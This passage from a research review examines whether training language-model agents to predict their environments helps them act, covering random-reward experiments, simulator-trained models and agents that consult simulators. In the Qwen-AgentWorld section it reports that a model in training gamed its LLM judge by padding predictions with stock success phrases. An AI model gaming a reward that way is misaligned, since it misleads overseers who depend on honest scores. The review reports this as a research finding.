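The model trained on coin-flip rewards improved at both acting and predicting, although those rewards contained no information about either. Its prediction accuracy rose by 7 points, more than half of the 11-point rise from training on true targets.

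This was probably not due to chance, because two more models showed the same result. To train them, Che and colleagues scored each group of eight predictions in the usual way, then shuffled the scores within the group, so a good prediction could receive a bad one's score. The model trained on shuffled scores from true targets reached a prediction accuracy of 52.00%, and the one trained on shuffled scores from wrong targets reached 49.58%, both above the untrained model's 45.75%.

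The researchers don't explain the rise. The models may have become better at following the prompt, or at stopping once they had described the action's effect, which would help with a judge that penalises extra events. A rise of several points on this test doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned anything about kitchens.

Shuffling the scores also made the agents worse at acting. Pass@1 dropped from 37.30% to 28.43% with true targets and from 34.55% to 31.72% with wrong ones. Keeping each score with its own prediction therefore helped even with wrong targets, though it helped more with true ones. This is some of the study's better evidence that correct content helps, but it applies only to the version with the list of commands.

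### Harder conditions

Without the list, the agent has to work out for itself which commands are possible, so knowledge of the environment might matter more. The prompt still includes eleven templates, such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)".

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Steps with no executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 1.09% | 98% |
| True targets | 8.95% | 52.92% | 65% |
| Wrong targets | 14.52% | 70.80% | 50% |
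| Coin flips | 14.34% | 74.09% | 56% |

The model trained on true targets did worst of the three. It was the best at predicting the result of a command, but it was also the most likely of the trained models to issue a command that didn't work.

The researchers repeated the experiment in ScienceWorld, which offers no list of commands.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
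| None | 0.73% | 9.50% | 36.67% |
| True targets | 1.65% | 11.50% | 71.67% |
| Wrong targets | 1.14% | 14.50% | 10.08% |
| Coin flips | 1.25% | 16.00% | 33.92% |

Here prediction accuracy did not rise with coin flips, so the 35-point rise with true targets must come from learning about the environment. Yet the model trained on true targets barely improved at acting. It solved 23 of the 200 tasks in 64 attempts, compared with 19 for the untrained model and 32 for the coin-flip model. However, it failed to execute a command on 76% of its steps, so it had little opportunity to use what it had learned.

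Another experiment replaced rewards with distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's probabilities. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original Qwen model that was also given the next observation, either the true one or one from another transition. In ALFWorld with the list, the student reached 29.29% on pass@1 when the teacher had true observations and 26.69% when it had wrong ones. Training with wrong observations more than doubled the student's pass@1 but left its prediction accuracy at 43.80%, slightly below the untrained model's, so the pattern doesn't depend on GRPO.

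Che and colleagues also tested random rewards on VisualWebArena, where an agent uses websites by looking at screenshots. They trained a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to describe the next page and rewarded it at random. With 64 attempts per task, it solved 80 of 201 tasks, up from 70. They report this as a 14.3% gain, relative to the original 70. The evidence is thin, because the 95% interval is 1 to 19 extra tasks and pass@1 rose only from 11.48% to 12.66%. They didn't train versions with true or wrong targets, so the experiment can't show how much correct predictions would have added.

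### What changed in the agents' behaviour

Che and colleagues' explanation is that training made the agents consider more actions and repeat themselves less. In ALFWorld with the list, the untrained model spent 25% of its steps in loops of the same observations and actions, compared with 2–3% for all three reward-trained models. The share of steps with no executed action fell from 63% to between 14% and 19.5%. Together with the number of turns per episode, these figures imply that the untrained model carried out about 11 actions per attempt and the trained models 19 to 21. An agent that carries out nearly twice as many actions will find more of the objects it needs, even if its beliefs about the environment are no more accurate.

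Changes in the written reasoning were smaller. A language model read 300 steps from each agent and marked those where the agent dropped one proposed action for another. The share of marked steps rose from 6% to between 9% and 12% with the list, and from under 1% to between 2% and 6% without it. These labels are rough, since a separate review confirmed only 40 of 60 such cases. Reconsidering an action on one step in ten seems unlikely to triple the success rate. The fall in loops and failed commands is large enough to explain the gain, but it is partly the same improvement measured another way.

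At 710 fixed points in the game, all four models preferred similar commands when they had to choose without reasoning. After writing out their reasoning, the three trained models chose actions more like one another's and less like the untrained model's. But their predictions differed greatly, and the model trained on true targets gave the real next observation, against a mismatched one, odds about 10,000 times those given by the model trained on wrong targets. Training seems to have changed how the models reasoned about which action to take, in much the same way whatever they had learned to predict.

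### Why random rewards might help

Random rewards had already produced gains in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and rewarded its answers by coin flip. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 points when they rewarded certain wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

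The Qwen model had a useful habit that it didn't always follow. It often reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run, and 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to a detail of GRPO called clipping. For each token, GRPO computes

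ρ = probability under the updated model / probability when the model wrote it

and stops rewarding changes that take ρ outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. They argue that this limit favours behaviour that the model already considers likely.

Clipping should not matter in the household experiment. At the first update on a batch of predictions, the two models are the same and ρ is 1, so the limit has no effect. Che and colleagues made only one update per batch. Without clipping, a coin-flip reward doesn't push the model in any direction on average. If A is the advantage and y is the model's response, the expected update is

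E[A × ∇ log P(y)] = E[A] × E[∇ log P(y)] = 0

because A doesn't depend on y. Each single update still changes the model, but the changes should mostly be noise.

The entropy term in the training settings, which has a weight of 0.001, may have pushed the model in a consistent direction whatever the rewards were. Such terms normally give the model a small bonus for varied output, which could widen its search and raise pass@64. This can't be the whole explanation, because the distillation runs improved without an entropy term. A simple control would be to keep the bonus and set every reward to zero.

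The coin-flip result also seems to conflict with the control in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, where rewarding the model only for correct formatting barely helped it act. The format reward may have given the model very little training, because if all eight responses to a prompt have the correct format, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. With coin flips, all eight rewards match in only one group in 128.

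Other researchers doubt that clipping explains the results in mathematics either. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen much of the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat format, since the untrained model scored far better without it. Something similar could be true of a household agent that starts out unable to execute most of its commands.

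Memorised test questions can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also got large gains on synthetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They suggest that such training can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't fully use. When they replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one model still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. The coin-flip household agent also practised on prompts that described a kitchen and told it to reason step by step, so it may have become better at using knowledge it already had. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the cause of these gains as an open question, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

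### Limits of the experiment

Wrong targets still show the model how ALFWorld words its replies and which objects a kitchen contains. The histories in the prompts are also correct, so the model still sees commands that worked. The coin-flip model is a useful check because its rewards didn't favour even the game's wording. Its pass@1 was four points lower than that of the model trained on wrong targets.

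The prediction test may also exaggerate how much the model trained on wrong targets had unlearned. The test used the same prompt as the training, which tells the model that it is a world model and asks for the next observation, so the model could have learned to answer this request badly while still representing the kitchen accurately for other purposes. The damage wasn't confined to the test, since the bad predictions sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning as an agent, as when it wrote that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple. But nobody has probed its activations, so the study shows only that an agent can improve while its explicit world-model accuracy falls, not that it doesn't need an internal representation of its environment.

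All the models were Qwen2.5 models with about seven billion parameters. Random rewards had worked best for mathematics in this family, so Shao and colleagues warn against relying on Qwen alone. Even within the family, they found that the general-purpose models gained clearly from every reward except the random one. A stronger agent that rarely loops or issues impossible commands would have less to gain from general improvements, so correct information might account for more of its progress.

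Che and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and their error margins cover only the choice of tasks. This is a particular problem with random rewards. When Mao and colleagues trained one version of OLMo-2 on its own answers 16 times, its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 13.7 points, but it reached 57.0% in the best run. The coin-flip agent's lead on pass@64 could easily be luck. Shuffled scores are also random for any individual prediction, yet the two models trained on them reached only 71.53% and 75.55%. The broader finding is less likely to be luck, because all three of these models did much better than the untrained one.

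### Why PaW's shuffled observations did so little

PaW and the audit seem to contradict each other because they measure gains from different starting points. PaW measures what prediction adds to an agent that is already learning from rewards, while the audit measures gains over an untrained model.

| ALFWorld success | PaW | Audit, with list |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 70.0% (reward only) | 11.48% (untrained) |
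| Correct observations | 77.9% | 37.30% |
| Mismatched observations | 72.2% | 34.55% |
| Gain that survives the mismatch | 2.2 of 7.9 points | 23.1 of 25.8 points |
| Loss caused by the mismatch | 5.7 points | 2.75 points |

With mismatched observations, 28% of the gain survives in one study and 89% in the other, yet the mismatch lowers the score by only a few points in both. Most of what the untrained model gained was probably basic competence, such as issuing valid commands and not going round in circles. Reward training teaches this too, so PaW's 70.0% already included it. The further gain from prediction was smaller and depended more on getting the facts right.

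*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. It began with an agent that had already learned from rewards and completed 57.1% of ALFWorld tasks. At each step, the agent proposed four actions, and a separate model predicted what each would lead to. A critic, a network that estimates the chance of success from a given situation, then chose the action with the most promising predicted outcome. Training the agent to prefer the chosen actions raised its success rate to 65.3%. With the same amount of training on the actions it had proposed most often, its success rate was 56.9%. Extra training helped this agent only when it contained useful information. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the predictions contributed, because the choices also depended on the critic's estimates, and the agent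 itself never learned to predict.

Different starting points may not be the only reason for the disagreement. In the audit, the model writes its reasoning before each prediction, and the rewards also apply to that reasoning. If the general benefit comes from practice at reasoning, PaW can't provide it, because its prediction loss covers only the observation. Mismatched observations may also have trained PaW's model less than correct ones did, because of how the loss treats unlikely text. The shuffled test also used a much smaller model than the audit.

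Giving each of the audit's four models reward training would test the account directly. In earlier experiments, practising prediction before reward training added six or seven points to the final success rate. If training on wrong targets or random rewards added as much, the benefit would have little to do with accurate prediction. If only true targets gave that gain, the audit's findings would apply mainly to an early stage of training, when almost any practice helps.

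Without the list of commands, true targets did worst. Replacing them with wrong ones raised pass@1 by 5.6 points and increased the number of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts by 49. Neither the starting point nor the form of the training explains why true targets did worst here.

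## Whether agents use the predictions they can make

Prediction tests and success rates don't show whether an agent uses its predictions when it chooses an action. One of the household models in Che and colleagues' study predicted that heating an apple would fail, gave the command anyway and succeeded. An agent could have an excellent world model and never use it, or use it and act no better. Either would help explain why accurate predictors in that study were hardly better agents than inaccurate ones. The developers of the Qwen models argue that their agent uses its predictions and acts better as a result. Experiments that gave agents a separate simulator have had more mixed results.

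### A language model trained to simulate environments

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two language models to simulate the environment. Each model takes the history and an agent's action, then generates what the environment would return. The models cover terminals, code repositories, search engines, tool servers, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers, with screens described in structured text.

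Some of these predictions take several steps. In one terminal example, a missing program has kept a local server from starting. A request to the server therefore returns nothing, and a second program prints an empty-input error. The model has to work through this chain to predict the error message correctly.

The training has three stages. The first is continued pre-training on recorded interactions and on texts about subjects such as law and medicine, which a simulator of specialist software might need. Replies that only repeat the action teach the model little, so the loss includes only 5% of their tokens. In the second stage, the model learns from 7,094 examples to reason before it writes an observation.

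The third stage is reinforcement learning. A language model judges each prediction against the real observation, and automatic checks supply a smaller part of the reward. The checks were needed because the model being trained had learned to get higher scores from the judge by padding its predictions with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

To test the result, the researchers built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 real observations that leading agents received while working on established benchmarks. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real observation and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. It doesn't penalize errors in details that nobody could predict, such as timestamps. The ratings become a score out of 100, which is not the percentage of correct predictions.

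Training raised the smaller model's score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7, just above GPT-5.4 at 58.3.

Some of this improvement may have little to do with knowledge of environments. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model using only the reinforcement learning stage and only terminal data. Its score rose by 14.2 points for terminals and 11.8 for search engines, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to general knowledge of how environments respond. But practice with terminals can hardly teach a model what a search engine will return, so much of the gain in search probably came from learning to write observations in a way the judge rated highly.

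### Gains on seven agent tests

The researchers then asked whether practice at prediction improves acting. They started with a 35-billion-parameter model that had no world-model training, put it through only the reinforcement learning stage, and ran it as an agent without further training.

| Test | What the agent does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Solves problems in a terminal | 33.3 | 39.6 |
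| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Does longer software tasks | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Fills in tables from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | Does everyday digital work | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | Does everyday digital work | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 | Calls software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The model improved on all seven, although in this stage it had only practised making single predictions and had never called a tool.

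It is less clear that accurate predictions caused the improvement. The original model had received only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning on almost any long, difficult text might have improved it. Zuo and colleagues note that predicting observations exercises reasoning, instruction following and long-context handling.

The last three tests in the table come from domains absent from the prediction training, yet their scores rose by 9 to 11 points, compared with 3 to 6 on the terminal and software tests. If the improvement came from knowledge of particular environments, one might expect larger gains on the terminal and software tests, though the tests differ too much for a firm comparison. A model trained on mismatched observations would be a useful control, because most of the gain in Che and colleagues' household study remained when the targets were wrong.

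### Predictions written before acting

Zuo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agent's written reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They selected the turns where it explicitly predicted the terminal's reply, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the real reply in meaning. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before the prediction training to 78.3% afterwards.

Their main example is the task of setting up a mailing list. Emails to a certain address have to reach a program called Mailman, but the mail server, Postfix, rejects the address because it doesn't recognise the user. Both versions of the agent configured Postfix to route the list's mail to Mailman and received this error.

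The agent without prediction training assumed that Postfix decides where to send a message before checking whether the recipient exists. It predicted that correct routing would be enough, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. The trained agent correctly predicted that Postfix would reject the address before checking the routes. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and this solution passed every test.

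Here a single belief about the order of two steps explains both the prediction and the action, as the shared-mechanism reading would suggest. But the error message had already pointed to the recipients, and the untrained agent had seen its routing fail. The agent may have struggled more because it didn't learn from the reply than because it couldn't predict it.

Zuo and colleagues call the rise in accuracy "direct evidence" that the agent performs better because it predicts before acting. The two accuracy figures cover different situations, because each version of the agent took its own route through the tasks and only turns with a written prediction counted. The claim would be strong even if the situations were the same.

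Suppose the trained and untrained agents both get 90% of easy predictions right and 50% of hard ones. If half of the untrained agent's predictions are easy, its accuracy is 70%. If 70% of the trained agent's predictions are easy, its accuracy is 78%. The published figures could therefore arise without any improvement in prediction, for instance if the trained agent more often commented on commands with obvious results. Some real improvement is likely, since the model had just practised this skill, but its size is uncertain.

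The researchers also didn't alter any predictions to see whether the action changed. An agent might choose an action first and then write a prediction that justifies it. To test for this, they could replace the sentence about Postfix rejecting the address with its opposite, let the agent continue, and see whether it went back to the routing settings. Edits of this kind made the evidence from the Sokoban agent's plans convincing. They would be easier on a language model, because the prediction is in plain text.

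### Whether stronger agents predict better

AgentWorldBench also scores general models that had no special training as simulators. The more capable ones generally do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 53.0, and the larger version of Qwen3.5 beat the smaller one by seven points.

The ranking has exceptions, however. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6, slightly less than its predecessor, because it did 15 points worse at predicting tool servers' replies. Qwen3.6-35B scored 42.9, five points below the older Qwen3.5 model of the same size. Bigger models also tend to be better at most things, so even a ranking without exceptions wouldn't show a special connection between acting and predicting.

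In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven general models on both acting in the game ALFWorld and predicting its replies. The models made their predictions with either no examples or three in the prompt, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the game's text exactly.

| Model | Tasks completed | Correct predictions, no examples | Correct predictions, three examples |
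|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 65% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74% | 43% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 45% | 64% |

Without examples, the correlation between how well a model acts and how well it predicts is almost exactly zero. GPT-5 was the best agent but the worst predictor, and GPT-4o-mini predicted better despite failing nearly every task. With three examples, the correlation is about 0.4.

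Three examples can't have taught GPT-5 much about kitchens, so many of its original errors must have been in the wording. Seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion from either correlation. But someone who used this test without examples to judge world models would have concluded that the best agent had the worst world model.

### A perfect simulator that agents used badly

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models that can read images consult a simulator before acting. In the agent tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. An agent could try a move in the copy and see the true result before deciding whether to make it for real.

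The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating to a target seen from a first-person view, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The table shows how often each model consulted the simulator at least once when it had the choice. It also gives success rates without the simulator, with the simulator as an option, and with instructions to simulate every action before taking it.

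| Model | Tasks with a consultation | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with required simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
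| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could consult a perfect simulator, and one did no better. Even Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator on almost every task, scored eight points lower than without it.

The models used the simulator less often in a second set of tests, where the questions were about pictures and the simulator was a video generator. Six of the nine used it on about 1% of questions or fewer, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by no more than a point.

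GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were the exceptions in the agent tasks, though their average gains were tiny. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where looking ahead should be especially valuable because a careless move in either game can ruin the attempt. But these gains amount to only about eight and five extra tasks out of 64 in a single run, and GPT-5 did slightly worse at navigation, so some of these differences could be chance.

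Requiring every model to simulate first made the results much worse, but the turn limit probably explains much of that. Each attempt was limited to 15 turns, and in the published algorithm a simulation uses up a turn. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it averaged 14.4 turns and 12.3 simulations per task. That would leave about two turns for real actions, so its 4% success rate is not surprising. Optional simulations also use up turns, and Llama 4 Maverick made almost five per task. Repeating the experiment without counting simulations towards the limit would show how much of the harm comes from lost turns and how much from bad use of the simulations' results.

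The models also sometimes used the simulator badly. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare attempts with and without the simulator and label what went wrong. Its main label agreed with human judgement in 49 of 60 cases. In the agent tasks, the models often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to decide what to simulate, interpret the result and act on it.

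Attempts with more simulations also succeeded less often, possibly because agents simulate more on hard tasks, which are also more likely to fail.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and none had been trained to use this tool. Training might teach a model when running a simulation is worth using a turn. A simulator in a separate program also differs from a world model inside the agent, which can guide a choice without the agent deciding to consult it, as the Sokoban network's plans did.

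### Writing about the future without foreseeing it

If agents make poor use of a separate simulator, they could instead be trained to write about the future as part of their reasoning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried this with a two-billion-parameter model in *Internalizing the Future* (2026). Before each action, the model had to describe how it expected the task to unfold, list some keywords, assess the plan and state its confidence.

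Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to use the required format in 99.86% of its output on search tasks, where the agent looks up facts to answer questions. But its average score was 37.4, compared with 38.2 for a model fine-tuned without the extra text. After both models also received reinforcement learning, the scores were 47.0 with the extra text and 46.1 without it. Llama and Qwen models also showed little benefit.

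Zhang and colleagues call this a gap between format and capability. In their view, the model had learned to imitate foresight without being able to predict anything. They support the claim of poor predictions with examples rather than a measure of accuracy. The scores do show that writing about the future helped the model little.

Their remedy begins earlier, with mid-training, a large-scale phase between general pre-training and fine-tuning. The model trained on 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories. For many of the search and mathematics trajectories, another model, DeepSeek V3.1, read what happened after an action and wrote a short passage to insert before it. The passage outlined a route to the answer, noted what was still missing, and estimated the chance of success. DeepSeek had instructions to avoid specifics, so it might write "expect to find a candidate name" without giving the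 name.

After this, a few thousand examples taught the model to put such passages in a fixed format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for answering correctly, for listing keywords that later turned up in the attempt, and for stating its confidence accurately. The reward for confidence was

R = I − (q − I)²

where q is the stated confidence as a fraction, and I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that claims 90% confidence gets 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. If it is right half the time, that averages 0.09, whereas claiming 50% would average 0.25. In general, the average is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success.

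The full method scored 50.6 on search. A more informative comparison keeps the same standard reinforcement learning and changes only the mid-training and whether the agent writes about the future before acting.

| Mid-training | Agent doesn't write about the future | Agent writes about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Trajectories with passages about the future | 45.2 | 49.1 |

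The passages in mid-training helped only an agent that went on to write similar ones itself. This would fit a model that had gained some foresight but had to write its predictions out to use them. A less interesting possibility is that the agent in the bottom left cell had to act in a different format from the one it had practised.

It is also doubtful how much of this foresight concerns the environment. Most of the passages describe what the agent plans to do, such as confirming a musician's name and then searching for an album. DeepSeek, a much larger model, wrote them knowing how the attempt ended, so the smaller model may simply have learned to plan better. The keyword reward does little to tie the plans to real results. In one training sample the keywords are "agent, target, biographical, fact, search", and removing this reward lowered the final score only from 50.6 to 50.1.

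In mathematics, the same four combinations scored between 27.8 and 28.4, and the full method scored 29.5. The published scores have no error margins, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Training on passages that describe the wrong future would help show whether the content of the passages matters.

### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues had more success with a separate simulator. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the environment's replies, using trajectories collected with GPT-4o, including failed ones. Its predictions matched the actual replies exactly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% in ScienceWorld.

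These figures are much higher than in the earlier household experiments partly because the simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as a mug in a closed microwave. The simulator scored 70.6% in TextWorld, another text game, where it had no such description, and 79.1% in WebShop, where it had to guess what a product search would return.

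The simulated ALFWorld also stayed reliable over whole tasks. When the researchers replayed agents' actions from the simulation in the real game, the success rate was 96% of what agents achieved by playing the real game directly. In WebShop the figure was 67%.

They nevertheless chose WebShop to test whether the simulator could help an agent avoid mistakes. A purchase there ends the task, and the agent can't undo it. So before buying, the agent had the simulator predict whether the purchase would meet the customer's request, and kept shopping if it wouldn't. The table gives the share of tasks completed with different limits on the number of checks. The last column comes from the paper's first version, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025).

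| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

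Every agent did better with checks than without them, though the gains were often small. More checks weren't always better. The researchers suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's context with material that disturbs its later choices.

An imperfect simulator helped all seven agents in WebShop, while an exact copy of the environment harmed most of the agents in Qian and colleagues' study. The tasks and models differ, but so does the way the agents used the simulator. In WebShop, a fixed rule determined when to run the simulator, what to simulate and how to use the result, all decisions that Qian and colleagues found their agents making badly. The rule also limited the checks to the one action that the agent couldn't undo.

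The improvement may come from the simulator checking whether a product fits the request, rather than from predicting what the shop will do. The simulator had learned from 70,000 trajectories which purchases succeed, so it could provide a second check. Even random refusals might help an agent that buys too hastily, because each one sends it back to look further. Comparing the simulator with random refusals at the same rate would test that possibility.

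An agent can also benefit from a simulator that it never consults. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one agent on 1,000 successful trajectories from the real ScienceWorld and another on 1,000 from a simulated version, and the two did about equally well. Zuo and colleagues trained a search agent entirely in a simulator that made up every web page. The agent scored 50.3 on real searches in WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. They instructed the simulator to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open pages and read them. In both cases the world model was a tool that the developers used for training, and the agents' better results don't show that they had acquired world models of their own.
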